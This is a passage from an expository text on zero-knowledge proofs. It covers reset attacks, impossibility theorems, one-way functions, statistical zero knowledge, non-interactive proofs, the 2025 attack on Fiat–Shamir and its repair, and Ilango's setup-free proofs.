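Some real verifiers can rewind the prover. *Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) describes an attacker who captures a smart card and disconnects its battery to return it to its initial state. The attacker may be unable to read the card's memory, but if the card makes the same random choices again, the attacker can run the extractor and get the secret.

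In *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) asked whether any zero-knowledge proof could still reveal nothing when the verifier can restart the prover as often as it likes and force it to reuse its random choices. They call a protocol with this property resettable zero knowledge. The three-colouring protocol lacks it, because a prover that reuses its random choices cannot rename the colours afresh.

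A proof of knowledge for a hard problem cannot be resettable zero knowledge if its extractor works only by running and rewinding the prover. Such an extractor is a verifier that resets the prover. If the protocol were resettable zero knowledge, a simulator could reproduce the extractor's output, including the witness, without the prover, so the witness would have been easy to find.

Proofs that show only that a witness exists can remain zero-knowledge even when the verifier can reset the prover. Canetti and colleagues proved that every NP statement has such a proof if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. In their method, the verifier first commits to its questions, and the prover derives its random choices from that commitment using a secret pseudorandom function. If the verifier resets the prover and repeats the commitment, it can only ask the same questions again. If it changes the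 commitment, the prover's choices look newly random.

Proving one's identity under resets is even easier. Bellare and colleagues have the user sign random documents chosen by the verifier, with a signature scheme that uses no randomness and keeps no record of earlier signatures. This method requires only one-way functions. *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, by Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues, considers zero-knowledge protocols in which the attacker may reset either party.

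Even the extractor may be unable to rewind a prover running on a quantum computer, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the prover's answer may damage its state irreversibly. An older method by Unruh collects $k$ accepting answers from a prover that succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, but the method works with probability only about $\varepsilon^{2k-1}$. If the prover succeeds half the time, this is 1/8 for two answers and $1/2^{99}$ for 50.

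*Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows how to repair the prover's state after each answer, so that the extractor can collect as many answers as it needs. The method works for protocols in which an efficient prover cannot detect that its accepted answer has been measured. It does not make Schnorr's protocol secure against a large quantum computer, which could calculate discrete logarithms directly, but it is useful for short proofs of long computations, whose extractors need many answers.

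### Identification, and what the extractor leaves out

Feige and colleagues wanted proofs of knowledge mainly for identification. A password or card number identifies its owner by revealing a fixed secret, which a dishonest verifier can copy and reuse. In their scheme, the secrets are square roots modulo a large number that nobody can factor. When the scheme uses five secrets and four rounds, an impostor has about a one in a million chance of passing. Each party then needs about 12 multiplications on average, compared with about 1,000 for identification with RSA.

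Schnorr reduced the work further. His smart card computes $a$ while idle, so when the challenge arrives it does little more than multiply a 140-bit number by a 72-bit one. Replacing the challenge with a hash of the first message and a document turns the protocol into a signature scheme. Schnorr warned against carelessly using the same key for both identification and signatures, because a dishonest verifier could send such a hash as its challenge and obtain a signature on a document of its choice.

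A proof of knowledge does not establish who or where the prover is. Someone who relays messages between a distant card and the verifier can pass as the cardholder without learning the secret. Bellare and colleagues do not count this as a real attack, since the card answered the questions.

The extractor's guarantee also covers only finding a witness for the stated claim. If a user knows the discrete logarithms of both 13 and 3 and proves that she knows at least one, the extractor may recover only one of them. From Schnorr's prover it recovers the number 7, but not how the prover got it or whether the prover has shared it. To prove anything more, the parties have to include it in the claim, in a form that a program can check quickly.

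## What theorems say zero knowledge cannot do

The zero-knowledge protocols for graph problems take at least three messages, require both the prover and the verifier to use randomness, and leave a small chance of error. The ones that work for every NP statement also assume that one-way functions exist, and an opponent with unlimited computing power can break either their secrecy or their soundness. Several theorems show that most of these limitations are unavoidable.

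Most of the proofs turn the simulator, which efficiently produces convincing conversations about true statements, into an efficient program that decides whether a statement is true. This works if the protocol is too simple, and the verifier could then run that program instead of talking to the prover. A problem is "easy" in these theorems if an efficient program, which may toss coins, can decide it with a small chance of error. The class of easy problems is called BPP.

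### One message or two

Goldreich and Oren prove that if the prover sends a single message, and the verifier tosses some coins and decides, the protocol can be zero knowledge only for easy problems. They prove this with a program that decides a statement in three steps.

1. Run the simulator, which produces a message from the prover and a set of coin tosses for the verifier.
2. Discard the simulated tosses and toss fresh coins.
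3. Accept the statement if the verifier would accept the simulated message with the fresh tosses.

A real prover sends its message before seeing the verifier's coin tosses, so if the statement is true, the message must work for almost all tosses. A simulated message must do the same, or testing it on fresh tosses would distinguish it from a real one. If the statement is false, soundness means that every message fails for almost all tosses. The fresh tosses are needed because the simulator can produce a perfect record even for a false statement by choosing the coins to fit the message.

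In a two-message protocol, the verifier first sends a question computed from secret coin tosses. The simulator can see the coins of the verifier it is imitating, so it might use them to answer. Goldreich and Oren avoid this by considering a dishonest verifier that receives its question as outside information and passes it on. This verifier's simulator has to answer without knowing the coins behind the question. To decide whether a statement is true, one tosses the coins, computes the question, gives the simulator only the question, and checks its answer against the coins. If the statement is false, the simulator is in the position of a cheating prover and almost always fails.

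This argument depends on the strict definition of zero knowledge, which covers dishonest verifiers with outside information. Two-message protocols that reveal nothing to an honest verifier exist for some problems that seem hard. One is the protocol for numbers that are not squares, which leaks information only to a verifier that cheats. In a similar protocol, the prover shows that two graphs are not isomorphic by identifying which one the verifier secretly shuffled.

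Goldreich and Oren also show that a zero-knowledge proof for a hard problem must leave some chance of accepting a false statement. If the verifier never accepts a false statement, any accepting conversation the simulator produces proves the statement true, which makes the problem easy. The problem is also easy if the verifier uses no randomness, because a prover with unlimited power could then find in advance any messages that would get a false statement accepted, and succeed every time. A sound protocol can therefore have no such messages, so its verifier never accepts a false statement. Zero-knowledge protocols with a deterministic prover also exist only for easy problems.

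All these results assume that the parties share only the statement at the start. If both also receive the same random string in advance, a single message can be enough for a zero-knowledge proof.

### Three messages, and the verifier's own code

Goldreich and Krawczyk found two further limits, which apply to black-box simulators. These simulators run and rewind the verifier without inspecting its program. If a cheating prover's chance of success must be negligible, a three-message protocol can have such a simulator only if the problem is easy. The same is true of protocols with any fixed number of messages in which the verifier sends only random coins.

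The proof of the second limit considers a verifier that computes each message by applying a pseudorandom function to the conversation so far. Whenever the simulator rewinds this verifier and changes a message, it gets a new reply that looks random. Suppose the simulator makes $q$ requests and ends with an accepting conversation that contains $c$ of the replies.

A cheating prover could run this simulator during a live conversation about a false statement. It would guess in advance which $c$ of the simulator's $q$ requests will end up in the final conversation, forward those to the real verifier, and answer the others randomly. The guess is right with probability at least $1/q^c$, or one in a million for 1,000 requests and two replies. When $c$ is fixed, this probability is not negligible, so if the simulator worked for false statements, the prover could cheat more often than soundness allows.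 The simulator must therefore fail for false statements, and since it succeeds for true ones, running it shows whether a statement is true.

If the number of messages grows with the length of the statement, $1/q^c$ becomes negligible and the argument fails. That is why three-colouring can have a black-box simulator when its rounds run one after another.

When Goldreich and Oren defined black-box simulation, they wrote that any other way of proving a protocol zero knowledge was "hard to conceive". In 2001 Barak found another way, using a simulator that, as Vadhan recounts, makes use of the verifier's code.

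1. The prover sends a commitment. An honest prover commits to something meaningless.
2. The verifier replies with a long random string.
3. The prover gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that either the statement is true or the commitment contains a program that outputs the verifier's string when given the commitment as input.

The prover shows that either the statement is true or the prover has committed to a program that predicts the string the verifier sends next. An honest prover uses its witness for the statement. A prover with a false statement would have to predict a random string before the verifier chooses it, and for a string of 300 bits the chance of this is 1 in $2^{300}$. The simulator can commit to the verifier's own program, which outputs the verifier's string when given the commitment. This makes the second alternative true and gives the simulator a witness for it, so the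 simulator never needs to rewind the verifier. The verifier cannot tell which alternative the proof relies on.

The main difficulty is that the verifier's program may be longer and slower than any limit the protocol could set in advance. The prover therefore commits to a short hash of the program, and the third step uses a short argument about a long computation. This makes the whole protocol an argument, because a prover with unlimited power could find two programs with the same hash, which is assumed to be infeasible for everyone else.

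Barak's protocol has a fixed number of messages, and its verifier sends only random coins. It showed that Goldreich and Krawczyk's theorem, though correct, limits a way of proving secrecy rather than the protocols themselves. Barak's protocol uses more than three messages, so it does not contradict the three-message limit. Other limits, such as Holmgren and colleagues' result on parallel three-colouring, do apply to the protocols.

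### One-way functions are necessary

One-way functions are sufficient for zero-knowledge proofs of all NP statements. In the early 1990s, Ostrovsky and Wigderson asked whether they are also necessary. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (Chatterjee, Li and Vasudevan, 2026) explains their idea in the case where it is easiest to see, proofs that consist of one message and a shared random string.

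For a statement $x$ and coin tosses $\rho$, the simulator outputs a shared string $R$ and a matching proof. Let $f_x(\rho)$ be the string alone. This function is easy to compute, but if it is hard to decide whether $x$ is true, the function must be hard to invert. Suppose someone could invert it by finding random-looking coin tosses that lead the simulator to a given string. They could then decide whether $x$ is true by drawing a truly random $R$, finding tosses that lead the simulator to $R$, and checking the proof it produces with those tosses. If $x$ is true, the proof passes. If $x$ is false, soundness means that no efficient method finds a passing proof for more than a few random strings.

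Each statement $x$ has its own function, however. For every program that tries to invert these functions, there is some $x$ on which it fails, but different programs may fail on different statements, and there may be no known way to find one on which they all fail. Cryptographers call such a family an auxiliary-input one-way function. It does not seem to be enough for a commitment, because the sender has to pick a function before knowing which program will attack it. But if the problem is hard on average, the sender can draw $x$ at random, and the family gives an ordinary one-way function.

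Vadhan describes the result as a gap. Either one-way functions exist and every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof, or they do not exist and zero knowledge is possible only for problems that are easy on average.

Hardness on average is a stronger condition than hardness in the worst case. A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient program solves every instance, even if one solves nearly all the instances that turn up. Nobody has proved that if NP is hard in the worst case, it must also be hard on average. The same question is open for a larger family of problems that contains NP. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the question for this larger family is equivalent to one about how accurately an efficient program can estimate the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string. The paper also shows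 that a common type of argument, one that would still work if every program could consult the same outside source, cannot settle the question for the larger family.

Zero-knowledge proofs would close this gap. *One-Way Functions and Zero Knowledge* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2024) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when NP is hard in the worst case and every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof. (Hard here means that circuits of reasonable size could not solve NP problems, even with a circuit specially designed for each input length.) *A Note on Zero-Knowledge for NP and One-Way Functions* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2024) gives a shorter proof, which goes as follows.

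If NP is hard in the worst case and has zero-knowledge proofs, Ostrovsky and Wigderson's theorem gives a family of functions $f_x$, each hard for some attackers to invert. A standard construction turns each $f_x$ into a generator $G_x$, which stretches a random seed of $m$ bits into $2m$ bits that look random to anyone who cannot invert $f_x$. The claim that a string $y$ is an output of one of these generators is an NP statement, with $x$ and the seed as its witness. If $x$ has $n$ bits and $m$ is more than $2n$, the generators have at most $2^{n+m}$ outputs among the $2^{2m}$ possible strings, so fewer than one string in $2^n$ is an output.

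Suppose a program could decide this claim for most random strings and output "don't know" on the rest. It would answer "no" to most random strings but almost never to an output of a generator. It could therefore tell the outputs of every $G_x$ from random strings, and could be used to invert every $f_x$. Since that is impossible, the claim is hard to decide on average. By assumption, every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof, including this claim, so a slightly stronger version of Ostrovsky and Wigderson's average-case theorem gives an ordinary one-way function.

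Two papers from February 2026 extend this to protocols with large errors. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the probability that the verifier rejects an honest prover, $\varepsilon_s$ the probability that it accepts a false statement, and $\varepsilon_z$ a test's advantage in distinguishing simulated conversations from real ones. If the three add up to 1, the protocol may be worthless, because such a protocol can be built without cryptography. A shared random string can determine, with these probabilities, whether the verifier always rejects, always accepts, or receives the witness openly.

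*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) shows that even zero-knowledge arguments with large errors can have strong consequences. Suppose NP is hard in the worst case, and every NP statement has a zero-knowledge argument with a fixed number of rounds, in which the verifier sends only random coins and the errors add up to noticeably less than 1. Then one-way functions exist, and with them four-message zero-knowledge arguments with negligible errors. A single round of three-colouring on a graph with 100 lines would qualify, although a cheating prover can pass it 99% of the time.

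The older method does not extend this far because it counts the simulator's error twice, once for the shared string and once for the proof. Chakraborty and colleagues give a contrived protocol with $\varepsilon_s = 1/4$ and $\varepsilon_z = 1/2$ for which Ostrovsky and Wigderson's procedure accepts true and false statements equally often. For one-message proofs, Chatterjee and colleagues fix this by adding the verifier's verdict to the output of $f_x$ and asking for coin tosses that lead the simulator to the string $R$ and the verdict "accept". Finding such tosses is then enough to accept the statement, and the error counts only once. They also cover protocols in which the number of rounds $k$ grows with the statement, if $\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + (2k-1)\varepsilon_z$ is less than 1.

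### Secrecy and soundness against unlimited power

A statistical zero-knowledge proof protects the prover's secret and the verifier's decision against opponents with unlimited computing power. SZK, the class of problems with such proofs, contains graph isomorphism, approximate versions of finding the shortest distance between two distinct points of a high-dimensional grid, and a problem equivalent to computing discrete logarithms. No efficient methods are known for these problems, but none of them is known to be NP-complete.

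Sahai and Vadhan proved that one problem is complete for SZK, as three-colouring is for NP. This means that the problem belongs to the class and an efficient program can translate every other problem in the class into it. The problem is to decide whether two programs that turn coin tosses into outputs are close or far apart, given that their statistical distance is either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two programs give to any set of outputs. It is 0 if the programs behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same output. Graph isomorphism is a special case. When one program shuffles $G_0$ and the other shuffles $G_1$, their distance is 0 if the graphs are isomorphic and 1 otherwise.

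A prover can show that two programs have output distributions that are far apart by identifying which program produced a given output. The verifier picks one of the programs by a coin toss, runs it, and sends the output to the prover, who says which program it came from. If the distributions are at distance $d$, the best possible prover is right with probability $(1+d)/2$. This is at least 5/6 if the distributions are far apart and at most 2/3 if they are close, so repeating the test lets the verifier distinguish the two cases with high confidence.

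Goldwasser and Sipser showed that a verifier who keeps its coins secret can be replaced by one who reveals them, if the two sides exchange a few more messages. Every problem in SZK therefore belongs to AM, the randomised version of NP, in which a prover can establish a "yes" answer by responding to a single message of random coins. Okamoto proved that if a problem's "yes" answers have statistical zero-knowledge proofs, so do its "no" answers. SZK is therefore also contained in coAM, the class of problems whose "no" answers have AM proofs. Fortnow, and Aiello and Håstad, had already shown in the 1980s that SZK lies in both classes by analysing simulators directly.

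If three-colouring were in SZK, a prover could therefore convince a verifier in two messages that a graph has *no* three-colouring. A colouring is a short witness that one exists, but there is no reason to expect a similar witness that none exists. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed that such two-message proofs would have consequences for the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy's first level contains NP statements, which have the form "there is an $x$ such that a condition holds", and their negations. The second level adds statements such as "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$ a condition holds", and each further level adds another alternation. Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that are not in the levels below it.

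If the negations of NP statements had AM proofs, a prover could prove a statement of the form "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$..." by naming $x$ and then proving the "for every $y$" part interactively. This conversation can be rearranged so that the verifier's coins come first, which gives an AM proof of the whole statement. An AM proof amounts to a statement in the opposite order, "for every set of coin tosses there is a convincing response". Swapping the order in this way would let one merge neighbouring parts of longer statements, so the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

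Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, NP-complete problems have no statistical zero-knowledge (SZK) proofs, and a protocol for all of NP has to let either its secrecy or its soundness depend on limited computing power. Researchers conjecture that the hierarchy does not collapse, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle the open question of P versus NP, because if P equalled NP, every level of the hierarchy would be easy. Nobody has proved that SZK contains a hard problem either, and *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) assumes that it does.

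Work on SZK has overcome another limit, which came from the method used. The "which program?" protocol is not zero knowledge, even for an honest verifier. At distance 2/3 the prover is wrong up to one time in six, and its mistakes may reveal information to the verifier. Sahai and Vadhan therefore first push large distances towards 1 and small ones towards 0, which makes the prover's answers predictable. In *Honest-Verifier Statistical Zero-Knowledge Equals General Statistical Zero-Knowledge*, Goldreich, Sahai and Vadhan then show how to protect the prover against dishonest verifiers as well.

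Sahai and Vadhan widen the gap between the distances with two operations. The first runs the programs $k$ times and hides the choice in whether the second program ran an even or an odd number of times. This turns a distance $d$ into $d^k$, which shrinks small distances faster than large ones. The second operation takes multiple samples from the same program, which increases both distances. If the large distance was $a$ and the small one $b$, bringing $a^k$ close to 1 takes roughly $1/a^{2k}$ samples. The small distance may then grow to about $(b/a^2)^k$, so the method works only if $a^2$ is greater than $b$. Distances of 2/3 and 1/3 meet this condition, since 4/9 is greater than 1/3, but 0.6 and 0.5 do not.

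Holenstein and Renner proved in 2005 that a broad class of methods cannot do better. Hu and Liu (2026), in *On quantum interactive proofs with a laconic prover*, used a method outside this class to prove that the problem is in SZK for any two fixed distances $a > b$, which answers the first open question on Sahai and Vadhan's list. They mix the two distributions in various proportions and measure how much the mixtures differ in entropy, a measure of randomness. A sum of these differences, with positive and negative weights, approximates the distance between the original distributions. Hu and Liu encode this sum as a difference in entropy between two new distributions, which reduces the problem to Entropy Difference, another complete problem for SZK. The weights grow exponentially as the gap between $a$ and $b$ narrows, so the method works only when the gap is at least about $1/\log n$. Hu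 and Liu show that no other choice of weights avoids this growth, so smaller gaps will need a different approach.

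## Proofs in a single message

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who asks the questions, so the prover must repeat it for each person they want to convince. Publishing one message that anyone could check at any time would be easier, but Goldreich and Oren's theorem rules this out for hard problems if the parties share only the statement in advance. Cryptographers usually avoid this limit by giving the parties a shared random string, or by having the prover compute the verifier's questions with a hash function. A construction from 2025 needs neither, but it relies on a weaker definition of zero knowledge.

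### A shared random string

In 1988, Blum, Feldman and Micali proposed a common reference string, public data that the prover and verifier both rely on. *Noninteractive Zero Knowledge for NP from (Plain) Learning With Errors* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2019) defines a proof system that uses such a string as three programs. Setup outputs the string $\sigma$. Prove takes $\sigma$, a statement $x$ and a witness $w$, and outputs a proof $\pi$. Verify takes $\sigma$, $x$ and $\pi$, and accepts or rejects. In the simplest case $\sigma$ is a long run of coin tosses, but some systems need a string with more structure, and then it matters who generates it.

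Soundness means that, for almost every string, no false statement has a proof that passes. In an argument, such proofs may exist but are infeasible to find. For zero knowledge, the simulator produces the string and the proof together, and no efficient test can tell the pair from a real string with a real proof. The simulator can therefore plant something in the string that helps it fake the proof. A real prover cannot, because it must use the string it is given.

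A trick by Feige, Lapidot and Shamir shows how this works. Let $G$ be a generator that stretches a 100-bit seed into 200 bits that look random, and let the shared string $r$ be 200 random bits. To prove $x$, the prover gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that "$x$ is true or $r$ is an output of $G$". The generator has at most $2^{100}$ outputs among $2^{200}$ strings, so $r$ is almost certainly not an output of $G$, and the proof can pass only if $x$ is true. The simulator picks a seed $s$, publishes $G(s)$ as the shared string, and uses $s$ as its witness. Nobody can efficiently tell that the string came from $G$ or which witness the proof used.

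The trick requires an existing one-message proof. In *Publicly Verifiable Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Lapidot and Shamir gave the first one that anyone can check and that works for every NP statement under a general assumption, that one-way permutations exist. An efficient prover needs permutations with a trapdoor. The method uses hidden bits, and *Lecture 12* by Katz, Horvitz and colleagues (2004) explains it in two stages.

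Imagine a row of random bits lying face down. The prover can see them all and turn over any of them, but cannot change them. The prover wants to show that a graph whose lines are arrows has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that follows the arrows through every point exactly once and returns to the start. Deciding whether such a cycle exists is NP-complete, like three-colouring.

Suppose the graph has 5 points and 8 arrows. The hidden bits form a table with 5 rows and 5 columns, in which a 1 stands for an arrow from the row's point to the column's point. The table describes a random cycle through all five points, so it contains five 1s and twenty 0s. (A further step, which the example leaves out, extracts such tables from uniformly random bits.)

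1. The prover picks a random renaming of the graph's points that places its secret cycle exactly on top of the hidden one.
2. It announces the renaming and turns over the 17 bits at the places where the renamed graph has no arrow.
3. The verifier accepts if all 17 bits are 0.

The five 1s must then be among the eight bits that are still face down, in positions where the graph has arrows. The graph therefore contains the whole hidden cycle, so a graph without a Hamiltonian cycle can never pass. The verifier sees only a random renaming and 17 zeros, which a simulator can produce without knowing any cycle.

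The second stage derives the hidden bits from the reference string. A trapdoor permutation is a function $f$ that permutes the set of $k$-bit strings. Anyone can compute it, but only someone with the trapdoor can invert it efficiently. The prover picks $f$ and keeps the trapdoor secret. The reference string consists of $k$-bit blocks $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$. To find hidden bit $i$, the prover computes $z_i = f^{-1}(r_i)$ and counts the positions where $z_i$ and $r_0$ both have a 1. The bit is 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd.

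To reveal a bit, the prover sends $z_i$, and the verifier checks that $f(z_i) = r_i$. The prover cannot change the bit because only one $z_i$ passes the check. The verifier cannot work out the other bits because it does not have the trapdoor.

The prover chooses $f$, so it could search for one whose bits let it cheat. Katz and colleagues therefore repeat the hidden-bits proof until the probability of cheating with any particular $f$ is at most $2^{-2k}$. If there are $2^k$ permutations to choose from, the probability that any of them allows cheating is at most $2^{-k}$.

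The simulator works in the opposite direction. It first chooses which bits to reveal, then picks strings $z_i$ that give those bits and sets $r_i = f(z_i)$.

### Letting a hash function ask the questions

Fiat and Shamir's 1986 method applies to protocols in which the verifier sends only random bits. The prover replaces each of the verifier's messages with a hash of the conversation so far, then publishes the resulting transcript.

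In the earlier example of Schnorr's protocol, with $p = 23$, $g = 2$ and $h = 13$, the prover's first message was $a = 8$. Now the prover computes the challenge itself, as $e = H(g, h, a)$, where $H$ is a public hash function. If the hash is 4, the response is 9, as in the live conversation, and the published proof is the pair (8, 9). Anyone can recompute the hash and check the response as before.

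The usual security argument treats $H$ as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns fresh random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever that input is repeated. A prover then cannot learn the challenge before choosing a first message. Pointcheval and Stern used this model in 1996 to prove that signatures made with the method are secure.

A cheating prover gets one attempt in a live conversation, but with a single-message proof it can keep trying new first messages in private until it gets a challenge it can answer. If it would pass the live protocol with probability $1/2^t$, then $Q$ attempts succeed with probability at most about $Q/2^t$. A cheat has about a one in a million chance of passing twenty live rounds of the graph isomorphism protocol, so forging the single-message version would take only about a million attempts, which is easy for a computer. With Schnorr's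 72-bit challenges, a forger needs about $5 \times 10^{21}$ attempts.

Secrecy is also simple to argue in this model. The simulator for Schnorr's protocol can still invent the conversation "4, 2, 5", with first message 4, challenge 2 and response 5. Since the simulator also plays the part of the oracle, it can declare that the hash of $(2, 13, 4)$ is 2. A real prover cannot choose the oracle's answers, just as it cannot choose the reference string.

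It matters what goes into the hash. Suppose the prover hashes only the first message $a$ and leaves out its public number $h$. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* gives a formula for a forgery. The cheat picks $a$ and the response $z$ freely, computes $e = H(a)$, and only then chooses a public number that makes the check come out right:

$$h = \left(\frac{g^z}{a}\right)^{1/e} \pmod p.$$

For example, say she picks $a = 6$ without knowing its discrete logarithm, gets the challenge 4, and picks $z = 5$. The formula gives $h = 12$. The check passes, since $2^5$ and $6 \times 12^4$ both leave remainder 9, so she appears to have proved that she knows the discrete logarithm of 12 when she does not. (She could find it by trial with numbers this small, but not with numbers of realistic size.) Hashing $g$, $h$ and $a$ together prevents this because changing $h$ changes the challenge. Programmers of real systems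 have nevertheless left $h$ out of the hash.

### Real hash functions are not random oracles

A real hash function is a short public program, and an attacker can use it in ways that are impossible with an oracle. Goldwasser and Kalai (2003) showed in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* that some three-message identification schemes are secure when run interactively but give insecure signatures with every possible hash function.

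In simplified form, the construction takes a secure scheme and borrows from Barak's protocol a second way to pass, which is to have committed in advance to a program that predicts the verifier's random string. With a live verifier this addition is harmless, as it is in Barak's protocol. But after the transformation the random string comes from the hash function, so a cheating prover can pass by committing to the hash function's code. That code takes the commitment as an input, so it doesn't have to contain its own commitment.

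This scheme is contrived to make the point, but for some ordinary protocols, cryptographers can prove that a suitable hash function works. One example is $t$ parallel rounds of a protocol with two possible questions per round, such as graph isomorphism. If the statement is false, the prover can answer at most one of the two questions in each round, so for each first message there is at most one list of $t$ questions it can answer. To cheat, it has to find a first message whose hash is that list. A hash function for which this is infeasible is called correlation intractable.

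Peikert and Shiehian constructed such functions for cases where an efficient program can compute the dangerous list. This covers protocols in which the prover encrypts its commitments, because a program with the decryption key can determine which questions the prover could answer. The hash function's key is a commitment to a dummy program. An attacker could not tell if the dummy were replaced with the program that computes dangerous lists. After that replacement, anyone who cheated successfully would also solve a problem about lattices (high-dimensional grids) that is assumed to be hard.

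The result was the first one-message zero-knowledge proof for all of NP based only on the difficulty of solving linear equations with small random errors, a problem that seems to resist quantum computers. It still needs a common reference string, which holds the hash key. The system is an argument with statistical secrecy if the key is uniformly random, and a proof with computational secrecy if the key is of another kind that looks the same.

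Systems in use mostly rely on faster hash functions that lack such a proof. Part of the case for them was that nobody had broken a natural protocol this way. As late as 2023, a lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare said there was no natural real-world example of a scheme that was secure with a random oracle but insecure in practice.

### The attack of 2025

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov gave such an example in *How to Prove False Statements* (January 2025). They attacked a standard argument based on the GKR (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum) protocol, which shows that a long computation was done correctly. Some blockchain systems use protocols of this family.

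The computation is a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications in a large finite number system. The prover claims that some witness makes the circuit output, say, the two numbers $(y_0, y_1)$, and commits to that witness. The verifier then takes the straight line with height $y_0$ at 0 and height $y_1$ at 1, and picks a random point $r$. In the remaining rounds, the prover works back through the circuit layer by layer to show that the line for the circuit's true output has the same height at $r$. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so if the claimed output is wrong, the two lines almost always have different heights at a random $r$.

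With Fiat–Shamir, $r$ is the hash of a short digest of the circuit, the claimed output and the commitment. Khovratovich and colleagues built a circuit that computes this hash. Given a witness $w$, their circuit does the following.

1. It treats $w$ as the digest of a circuit.
2. It computes the commitment to $w$.
3. It computes the hash $\gamma$ of the digest $w$, the output $(0, 0)$ and the commitment.
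4. It outputs $(\gamma, \gamma - 1)$.

The two outputs always differ by 1, so the claim that some witness produces $(0, 0)$ is false. To prove it anyway, the cheating prover uses the circuit's own digest as the witness, which makes $\gamma$ equal to the challenge $r$. If both are 5, for instance, the true outputs are 5 and 4, and the line through them is 0 at the point 5. The line for the claimed output $(0, 0)$ is 0 everywhere, so the two lines meet at the challenge. The claims left to prove are all true, so the prover can follow the honest protocol from there, and the verifier always accepts.

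In a second, more worrying version of the attack, Khovratovich and colleagues construct, for any circuit and any false output the attacker wants, another circuit that computes the same function but lets the attacker prove that output. An auditor could therefore confirm that the circuit computes the right function on every input and still not rule out the attack.

The attack works with every hash function that the circuit can compute, so switching to a different hash does not help by itself. But the attacker must be able to choose the circuit knowing the hash function and the commitment scheme, and the circuit must have enough layers to compute both. It also helps the attacker that a GKR prover commits only to the witness, not to every intermediate step. Khovratovich and colleagues describe variants whose circuit does not depend on the hash function, but these need far more layers or extra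 assumptions about the commitment scheme.

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) called this a glaring security issue for blockchains. The security specialist Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found it exciting as theory but did not expect practical breaks, because the situations are still highly contrived. Only the circuit is contrived, though, not the protocol, and an attacker can submit a contrived program wherever outsiders may submit their own. Schnorr signatures, by contrast, prove only one kind of claim, about a discrete logarithm, which leaves no room to insert a computation of the hash.

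Khovratovich and colleagues suggested using circuits with too few layers to compute the hash, or a hash with more layers, but did not claim that either would be secure. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) object that the verifier has to compute the hash too. If the hash were harder to compute than the circuit, checking the proof would take longer than running the computation.

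Their repair, published a month after the attack, adds a puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check. The prover hashes its first message to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the conversation together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the circuit has, so the circuit cannot compute the challenge. A cheating prover also cannot supply the solution as part of the witness, because it has to commit to the witness before it sees the puzzle.

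Arnon and Yogev make the prover build a large tree of hashes from the puzzle and open a random selection of its leaves. A prover who has done only half the work and opens $\lambda$ leaves has about a $1/2^\lambda$ chance of passing. Bitcoin's puzzles would not work here, because a lucky guess can solve one immediately.

They prove their repair secure for three-message protocols in a model where the attacker's circuit may consult the random oracle. The GKR protocol, which prompted the repair, has more rounds and does not fit the model, so there is evidence that the repair makes it secure but no proof. Some contrived protocols, including a version of Barak's, remain insecure even with the puzzle.

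### One message and no setup

In *Gödel in Cryptography*, Ilango (2025) constructed one-message proofs that need no reference string or random oracle. They have perfect soundness, meaning that no false statement has a proof that the verifier accepts. By Goldreich and Oren's theorem, these proofs have no simulator. Ilango instead requires only that nobody can feasibly prove that no simulator exists.

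More precisely, the definition depends on a chosen system of axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. A protocol is effectively zero knowledge to that system if any proof from those axioms that no simulator exists is too long to write down, because its length grows faster than any fixed power of the protocol's security parameter.

The construction reuses the "or" trick. Let $\psi$ be the statement that a certain logical formula has a solution. It is false, but ZFC has no short proof that it is false. To prove $x$, the prover sends a one-message witness-indistinguishable proof of "$x$ or $\psi$". Since $\psi$ is false, the proof can pass only if $x$ is true. If $\psi$ had a solution, a simulator could use it as the witness, and nobody could tell the difference. A proof that no simulator exists would therefore also show that $\psi$ is false, and ZFC has no short proof of that.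 (Ilango adds an axiom to cover the security of the underlying proof.)

This protects the prover against any attack whose success someone can check by running it. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that a protocol with a simulator never helps anyone find the witness. If an attacker did use the protocol to find witnesses, a record of the attack, combined with that proof, would be a short proof that no simulator exists. Since there is no such short proof, the attack is impossible. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) compares the situation to a lock that is insecure but that nobody can prove insecure. Nobody can pick such a lock, because picking it would prove it insecure.

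Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system like ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, suggests how to choose $\psi$. A bounded version, "there is no contradiction with a proof of at most $\lambda$ symbols", can be proved by checking every candidate, but that takes exponentially long. Pudlák showed in 1986 that ZFC has short proofs of the bounded version for ZFC itself, so Ilango proposes using a stronger system, ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is consistent. His $\psi$ is the statement that this stronger system has a short proof of a contradiction. It is only a conjecture that ZFC has no short refutation of this $\psi$.

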